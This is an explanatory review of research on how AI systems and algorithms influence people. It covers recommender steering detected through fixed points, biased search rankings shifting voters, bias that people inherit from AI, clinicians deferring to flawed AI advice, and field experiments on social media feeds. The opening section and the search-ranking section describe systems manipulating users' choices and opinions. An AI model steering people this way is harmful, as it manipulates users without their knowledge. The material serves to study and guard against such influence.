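A person who sees only the rewards for her own choices cannot easily tell that someone has arranged those rewards. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues propose looking for traces of this manipulation in her behaviour. They model choices with neural networks that have only four internal units, so researchers can inspect how a person's leanings change after each choice and reward.

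Their main measure is a fixed point, the leaning at which the model would settle if the same event kept happening. In the two-choice task, when an option repeatedly gave no reward, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under steering. If these figures are log-odds of choosing the option, steering raises the probability of choosing it from about 44% to 75%. People who would normally drift away from an unrewarding option would then stay with it.

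George and colleagues suggest fitting such a model to each user's logs and flagging anyone whose fixed point moves outside the normal range. This audit may be hard to use on a real feed, which has millions of options and no agreed record of how each user would behave without the feed. A user's fixed point may also move outside the normal range for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as a new job or baby. George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted, and that a person's starting point predicts how susceptible they are (a correlation of −0.60). If susceptibility means change from the starting point, some of that correlation is automatic, because people who start lower have further to rise.

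### The order of search results

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters, which they called the search engine manipulation effect. In the basic experiment, participants answer questions about two candidates, see search results ordered to favour one of them, and then answer the questions again. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a close replication, the shift reached 80% in some demographic groups, and other researchers have fully or partly repeated the experiment many times.

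These percentages are easy to misread because the usual measure, "vote manipulation power", is the relative increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reports a figure of 44.1% for a standard version of the experiment with 208 people. If half of them had supported the favoured candidate beforehand, about 72% would have done so afterwards, a rise of 22 percentage points. That is still very large for a search that lasted just over four minutes on average, in which people opened about four results. The figure was 48.7% when a box above the results gave a direct answer, but the difference was not significant.

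The published averages also show that the biased order worked almost entirely by making people think worse of the rival candidate, presumably because they read unfavourable pages about that candidate. Before searching, participants had almost equally good impressions of the two candidates. Afterwards, the favoured candidate's average rating had barely changed, from 7.10 to 6.90, while the rival's had fallen from 7.07 to 4.42. Ratings of trust followed the same pattern.

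In a nationwide American experiment with more than 2,000 people, Epstein and Robertson found that only 8.6% noticed the bias in the results, and these people shifted even further toward the favoured side, on average, than the rest. This suggests that awareness alone is poor protection. It does not prove that noticing a bias makes it more effective, because the people who noticed may have read more of the biased results.

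The researchers arranged the rankings by hand, so the experiments show what an owner could achieve by ordering results to favour a candidate. A ranker trained on clicks is not rewarded for either candidate's victory, though it could favour one if pages supporting that candidate attracted more clicks.

### Keeping a system's mistakes

An AI system's influence on people can continue after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify pictures of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended on which colour was more common. In the first experiment, 85 of the 169 psychology students saw recommendations that they thought came from an AI system. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong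 for the ten that had one particular mixture of cells. Students who saw them misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students working alone.

In a second experiment with 199 people, the recommendations stopped after 60 samples and everyone classified 25 more. People who had received the biased advice kept making the same kind of error. They had learned the correct rule at the start and practised it, so the advice must have changed how they applied it to those samples.

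*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports the same general effect in several other tasks, with people becoming more biased after repeated interaction with biased AI. One of the systems was a widely used image generator, so some of its evidence is not about task-specific systems.

The obvious remedy is to warn people. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, of AI bias, tried this in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. These are the error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong, with the two halves of each group in the second experiment averaged:

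| Experiment | What participants got | Errors in the first phase | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, told that 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI, told that 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI, with a general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI, with a general warning | 32% | 15% |
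| 3 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing a system's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The results of the first experiment were in that direction, but the direct comparison between the two wordings was not significant, and the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. The second experiment gives the best support for warnings, because people who read that AI systems "are not infallible" made about half as many errors as the others across the two phases.

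The third experiment was meant to replicate this but largely failed to while the AI was on. Warned people made almost as many errors as unwarned people, and about eight times as many as people with no AI. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people still did significantly worse than people who had never used it, but warned people did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced inherited bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and without the correction for multiple comparisons, warned people would also have done significantly worse than those with no AI.

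Most participants could see that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, people who were given no information about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its bad advice more often than any other group. A person can know how often a system fails without knowing which recommendations to reject. A warning about the kind of sample the AI gets wrong might work better, but the developer would have to know about the bias to give it.

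The participants were not clinicians, although the task was presented as medical, and clinicians have more knowledge and more to lose. On the other hand, the correct answer was visible in every picture, whereas a system's mistakes are rarely so easy to check in real decisions.

### From one session to years of use

All these experiments measured influence soon after it happened. Vicente and Matute turned off the AI and tested people in the same session, which lasted about 14 minutes in the later experiments. Their results cannot show whether the errors would last until the following week. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts in opinion. This makes long-term use of a biased system more worrying, but a series of exposures in an experiment is much shorter than years of daily use.

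Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate influence. A participant in a search experiment learns about the candidates from one set of results, while a voter also hears from friends, newspapers and the rival campaign. Users can close a feed they dislike, but participants seldom leave an experiment. Adomavicius and colleagues altered predictions by as much as 1.5 stars. If the effect is proportional to the alteration, a recommender that overstated its predictions by 0.2 stars would raise a user's rating by only about 0.07 stars.

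Other differences work in the opposite direction. A platform can observe one person for years and try many more items than an experimenter can. Even a small average effect could matter in a close election if it reached millions of voters. But multiplying a laboratory effect by a platform's number of users would not give a reliable estimate, because the effect may change with competing information, repetition and the freedom to leave. Measuring the effect outside the laboratory requires experiments on the platforms people use.

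## Experiments in which clinicians receive flawed advice

The lay participants who copied an AI's errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments had learned their task only minutes earlier. Clinicians have years of training, which might help them catch bad advice. Researchers test this by giving clinicians medical images or written patient summaries (vignettes) with advice that is sometimes wrong, then comparing their answers with a reference, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict.

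Some researchers invent the wrong advice. Others alter a real system's output, train a model to be biased, or pick cases that a real system got wrong. None of these systems learns from the clinicians' answers or gains anything when a clinician agrees with it, so when clinicians defer to an error, the system influences them without having any incentive to do so.

The results depend on what researchers compare clinicians' answers with. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation, counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI. The study's estimates came from a language model, but the same problem applies to task-specific systems. A better design also records what clinicians answer without advice.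 If the same people read the same cases twice, researchers leave about a month between readings, in the hope that the clinicians will forget their first answers.

### Ten correct suggestions first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated system presented as an AI. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

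| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the paper. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the category.

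Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. If the percentages in the table cover only those 40, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so the first two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the last two columns comes from bad advice, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging points out. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 55% alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 35. If they would have scored 40% alone, the gain was 40 points and the loss 20. An answer had to match the exact category to count as correct, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the radiologists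 missed 80% of cancers.

### Cancers without a prompt

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram readings made with and without commercial software. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with the software, which marks suspicious areas and scores them out of 100. The researchers had chosen a set with many of the software's errors, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms.

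For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. This supports the earlier concern that clinicians may take the absence of a sepsis alert as reassurance.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The readers' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% when they could see the software's mistaken prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software, and two did with it. The scores may have helped even though the prompts were wrong, because a low score could reassure readers about areas that already worried them.

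The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the drop in sensitivity to this change, writing that "the visual search itself contracted". But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Less searching probably explains some of the loss, but readers may also have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

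The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, so the results don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary screening. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists further limitations the researchers acknowledge: they tested one company's software, included few normal cases that the software had correctly left unmarked, and recruited readers with little experience using AI.

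### A model that takes old age for pneumonia

Errors that follow a pattern can be more harmful than scattered ones because they repeatedly affect the same patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested such errors on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

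Each clinician saw two vignettes without advice and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the University of Michigan, where the team worked, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers also randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected the prediction.

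| Advice | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. On these averages, advice without heatmaps would do more harm than good if more than about one in five cases received a biased prediction. A hospital might not notice if diagnoses became less accurate for patients over 80, because average accuracy for all patients could still improve.

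Real data can produce such a bias without anyone intending it. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that women are at lower risk, and clinicians who relied on it would miss more cases.

### Showing where the model looked

American regulators have called for medical AI to explain its outputs so that clinicians can catch its errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explaining the biased model's outputs with heatmaps reduced the loss in clinicians' accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have slightly increased the loss or reversed up to about two thirds of it.

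For patients over 80, the heatmaps could offer a clue to the flaw by highlighting low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia but indicates a patient's age. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then conclude that the prediction deserved little weight. Many doctors who can read a chest X-ray have no training in interpreting heatmaps of a model's attention.

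Heatmaps from a model that is simply inaccurate can also mislead people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays and, in Britain, sometimes interpret them. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Participants first gave their own opinion, then saw a heatmap, and then the model's prediction with its percentage confidence. When an injury or other abnormality was present, participants' average accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap and rose to 72% after the prediction.

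An experiment by Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology had a more encouraging result, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, enough to matter without looking absurd. The radiologists saw the recommendation before reading the mammogram in half of these cases and afterwards in the other half.

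| When the recommendation appeared | Biased decisions without heatmaps | Biased decisions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's own reading | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After it | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last round, after seeing every case twice. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the improvement is also smaller than the raw figures suggest. They report an odds ratio of 0.56 for recommendations shown first, which would reduce 36.1% to about 24%.

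The difference from Jabbour and colleagues' result may come from the kind of error. Pesapane's team altered the recommendation, but presumably the heatmap still came from the original model, so a radiologist might see a recommendation that didn't fit the highlighted area. In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmap accurately showed what a biased model was using, so it fit the recommendation. The readers also differed, since breast radiologists spend their days judging whether a spot on an image matters, while hospital doctors have many other duties. If the kind of error explains the difference, heatmaps help most when the model's output is altered before it is displayed, and least when the model itself has learned to rely on the wrong features.

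In an essay, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends that radiologists form an opinion before looking at the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. But his team's results suggest that it offers little protection by itself. Even after reaching a correct conclusion, radiologists changed it to match the wrong recommendation in about a third of the altered cases. That is close to the rate when they saw the recommendation first, though the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Recording a first opinion may still be useful, because a department can later check which opinions changed after radiologists saw the AI's output.

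Dratsch suggested other safeguards in RSNA's press release, including showing how confident the system is and making users feel accountable for their decisions. A confidence figure helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. On one examination, Rainey and colleagues' model missed an abnormality with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

### Experience

Less experienced clinicians usually follow wrong advice more often. In Pesapane's experiment, the least experienced radiologists made a biased decision in 41.7% of the altered cases when they saw the recommendation first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Each group had only two radiologists, so the exact difference is unreliable, but its direction matches the results from Dratsch and colleagues.

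*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper difference. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels that can burst), reading each scan with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. The program raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists first saw some examples in which the AI was correct.

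Without the program, the three trainees had rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly not an aneurysm. With it, they gave only 7 that rating, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists gave 19 of 30 the same rating with and without the program.

The trainees also gained the most from the program. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the other groups had little room to improve. A novice who accepts whatever the software marks will adopt its correct findings as well as its mistakes. Ideally, training would teach novices to reject the mistakes and keep the correct findings.

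Rainey and colleagues' results suggest that experience can reduce the harm from wrong feedback without reducing the benefit of correct feedback. Correct feedback from the model raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points and qualified radiographers' by 14.7, while wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. These differences are uncertain because each participant judged just three examinations, and across both groups the loss from wrong feedback was not statistically significant.

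Why people change their answers is less clear. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology trainees for their reasons. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. A trainee may learn something by looking at the image again after the advice, but gains no evidence from the image by merely feeling more certain.

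Experience seems to protect people better from a wrong prompt than from a missing one. Kim's experienced radiologists ignored false alarms, and Taib's read the falsely marked cases better with the software than without it, yet Taib's readers missed many more cancers when the software marked nothing. A false alarm gives an expert something specific to check, whereas without a prompt she has to decide how much longer to search. Kim and colleagues could not test the effect of missing prompts, because their scans included no aneurysms that the program had missed. Many of their readers assumed that the program's makers had designed it to miss very little.

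### Six difficult sepsis patients

In most of these experiments, clinicians can only accept or reject the advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied decisions in which a doctor can also accept part of the advice and change the rest. Patients with sepsis may need intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, and too much fluid can fill the lungs.

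The AI system in this study learned to reconstruct deliberately corrupted records of intensive care patients, and so learned which patients resemble each other. For each new patient, it finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

This method can give bad advice. One recommendation shown to physicians was to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors. Patients who had this treatment may have died less often because they were already recovering when their doctors chose it. Matching patients by their records can reduce this problem but not remove it.

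The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 other patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But its advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors are most likely to want help with such patients.

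The researchers wrote six vignettes based on complex real cases. A panel of five intensive care specialists, who did not see the AI's output, rated every available treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A treatment counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient was rated higher. Each case had 14 to 16 treatments, of which one to four were optimal.

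The 228 participants were American critical care physicians, and 92% of them had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each decided on treatment for four to six of the patients over the next four hours, with no advice for one randomly chosen case. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three advice formats for the others:

| Format | What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
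|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Only the vignette | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | The treatment with the lowest estimated mortality | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | Two or three treatments with low estimated mortality | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three treatments with the highest estimated mortality | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the 31.8% they would have scored by obeying it. Physicians without advice also did much better than 31.8%, so this comparison shows only that physicians did not simply obey. Scores were higher with a single recommendation (56.3%) than without advice (47.1%), which suggests that the recommendation helped, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The difference between a single recommendation and Options to Avoid was significant (p = 0.002).

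The researchers originally planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal decisions. In that analysis, the single recommendation also did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the gain over no advice was smaller. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that flawed advice need not ruin decisions, and weaker evidence that it improves them.

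### Changing half of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a decision "adjacent" if it was one step away from the AI's plan, such as the same fluids with one vasopressor instead of none.

Physicians who saw the recommendation chose the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who received no advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so the physicians deferred to some poor recommendations. The change in how often they chose adjacent plans did differ. The share of these choices fell from 48.7% to 21.3% with good advice and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% with poor advice, though the rise was not significant on its own.

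Physicians tended to accept the fluid part of a recommendation and adjust the vasopressor part. One vignette described a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, very low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to make vasopressors conditional on her response to fluid than those who saw no advice. The AI could not have suggested this because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans.

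Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move part of the way towards the advice. Some of the physicians' comments support this. One physician wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

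Luck could also explain this result. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Physicians who moved part of the way towards the AI's plan would therefore have improved their decisions in these cases, even if they had no idea whether the advice was good. The same movement would have made their decisions worse if the best treatment had been on the other side of the grid. The figures imply that the recommendation was optimal for only two of the six patients, so this explanation depends on the position of the best treatments in four cases. An experiment with more patients, including some for whom the AI's plan was far from the best one, could show whether physicians were using judgement or were lucky.

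### Why more freedom did not help

Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians' own reasoning. A doctor who sees several options has to choose between them, and one who is told only what to avoid has to come up with her own plan.

Physicians who saw Options to Consider chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without advice. When the listed plans were poor, the share choosing them still rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and physicians did not turn to adjacent plans as the other group had. A doctor who disagrees with the first of three options can take the second, rather than having to look elsewhere as with a single recommendation. Some physicians also found the lists confusing when contradictory plans had similar estimated risks.

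Options to Avoid had little effect because physicians seldom chose those treatments anyway. The exception was when the AI warned against a good treatment, which reduced the share of physicians choosing a treatment on the list from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians in this group commented that they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

The researchers suggest that both formats took more effort to understand and left less attention for the patient. Eight physicians complained that the AI added to their burden, and none of them had seen the format with a single recommendation. However, ratings of how easy the AI was to use did not differ significantly between the formats, so this explanation is tentative. The cases were also difficult and the advice mostly poor, so a different format might do best with easier patients or a more accurate system.

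### Why the results differ

Wrong advice cut sensitivity by 32 points in Taib's experiment, while mostly poor advice did not worsen the sepsis physicians' decisions. Part of the difference is that a doctor choosing fluids and drugs can follow half of a bad plan and still end up with a good one, whereas a reader who agrees with the software when it misses a cancer misses it too.

Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. Tests full of errors help measure what happens after an error, but they exaggerate the overall harm from a good system. In a 2025 experiment described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds that randomised trials in real screening mostly show benefits, while the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies. These findings are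 compatible, because software can help with most patients and still mislead doctors about the few it gets wrong.

When a condition is rare, most of a program's alerts can be false even if its error rate is low. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Suppose a program detects 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10% of people without one. In 1,000 scans, it would flag 19 people with an aneurysm and 98 without, so more than four in five alerts would be false. Half of the scans in Kim's study had false alarms, which may be less artificial than it sounds for a radiologist who mainly studies flagged scans.

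The error rate can also change how people respond to each error. In Rainey's experiment, trust in AI fell from about 4 to 3.3 out of 5 as participants encountered its mistakes. Doctors who work with a highly accurate system see few mistakes and may check it less carefully. In an editorial on Taib's experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues might overlook a decline in accuracy after a software update. Each error could therefore do more damage in ordinary use than in a test with many errors, even if the total damage is smaller.

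### What a vignette leaves out

Participants in these experiments usually choose when to take part, and nobody interrupts them. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, with all the facts on a page. Time pressure could make doctors more likely to accept the advice, or less likely to read it. Radiologists in Kim's experiment took 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without. A busy department would welcome the time saved, but it might then give each radiologist more scans.

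Participants in an experiment cannot be sued for how they respond to a vignette. Two of Kim's radiologists said that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding flagged by AI, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. In a real hospital, experienced doctors might therefore order extra scans for false alarms that they would dismiss in an experiment, even though the AI had not changed their judgement. The legal risk could also discourage doctors from overruling an AI that advised against treatment.

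Vignettes also replace the patient with a description. Many of the sepsis physicians wrote that they would want more information, such as a bedside examination of their own, which might help them notice bad advice. Some of Rainey's participants judged X-rays on their phones, where they could easily miss a fracture that would be clear on a hospital screen, so they may have relied on the AI more than they would at work.

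Clinicians can also revise real decisions. A doctor who gives too much fluid to a patient with sepsis may see the patient's breathing get worse and change the plan within hours, but a radiologist who misses a cancer because the software did not mark it may not find out until the next screening, years later.

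## Field experiments on social media feeds

Field experiments test influence outside the laboratory. Researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users on a platform they already use, leave a control group's feeds unchanged, and survey both groups weeks or months later.

Most of these experiments measure political attitudes, often including affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers report effects in standard deviations so that they can compare answers to different questions. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and a shift of 0.03 to about the 51st.

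### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet over three months the newest-first feed did not significantly change affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

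A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the science news site Scimex. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants ended up knowing less about the news but showed no detectable change in their beliefs or opinions.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. Facebook used an internal model to estimate each user's political leaning, then, for the treated group, lowered the ranking of content from friends, groups and pages with the same leaning as the user. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (about 143 posts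 a day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (about 92). The treatment did not detectably change any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

The study was large enough to have detected a large effect. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They also tested for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, and none of the 272 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

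Similarly, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment with more than 60,000 users in which removing political ads for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. Its academic partners had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

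### Switching X's algorithm on

All of these experiments took something away from people who had often used the platforms for years. If an algorithm had already changed their opinions, removing it might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, called "For you", and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's help, and paid them to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest had used the algorithmic one.

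The effects below compare people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. They are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Views on policy and current news (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
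| Conservative share of accounts followed | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed there considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. People did not change parties or come to dislike the other party more. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in views, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

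The asymmetry is probably not due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, if switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, results this asymmetric would occur about one time in 250. The estimate for switching off is also fairly precise, and is compatible with a reversal of at most about 0.03 standard deviations.

### The accounts people keep

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what users do with the posts they see. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each kind of feed for several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed showed fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11% against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against 22%). It also showed a slightly larger share of conservative posts (17% against 15%) and almost the same share of liberal ones.

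Some people who switched to the algorithm followed conservative activists it had shown them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off later would not remove them. At the end of the study, the share of posts in the chronological feed that came from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Among people who had started on the algorithm, switching it off changed neither whom they followed nor the share of conservative posts they saw.

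A separate experiment supports the idea that following an account can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports that young American adults given an incentive to follow progressive-minded video creators in 2024 moved to the left on policy. A comparison group followed creators of non-political videos, which helps to separate the effect of political content from that of spending more time on social media.

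The evidence that X's influence persists is less direct, because nobody in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers inferred persistence from two groups of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than those who had kept the default, and they may have differed in other ways. Adjusting for measured differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would switch people to the algorithm for seven weeks, switch half of them back, and survey everyone a few months later.

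New follows also can't explain every null result at Meta. They could explain why a chronological feed made no difference, since that feed still shows accounts the user has started following. But Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from those accounts when they shared the user's politics, and still found no effect.

### Moving hostile posts

Another way to test a feed is to change the ranking of particular posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's cooperation in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model on the server scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic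 practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back, all within about three seconds.

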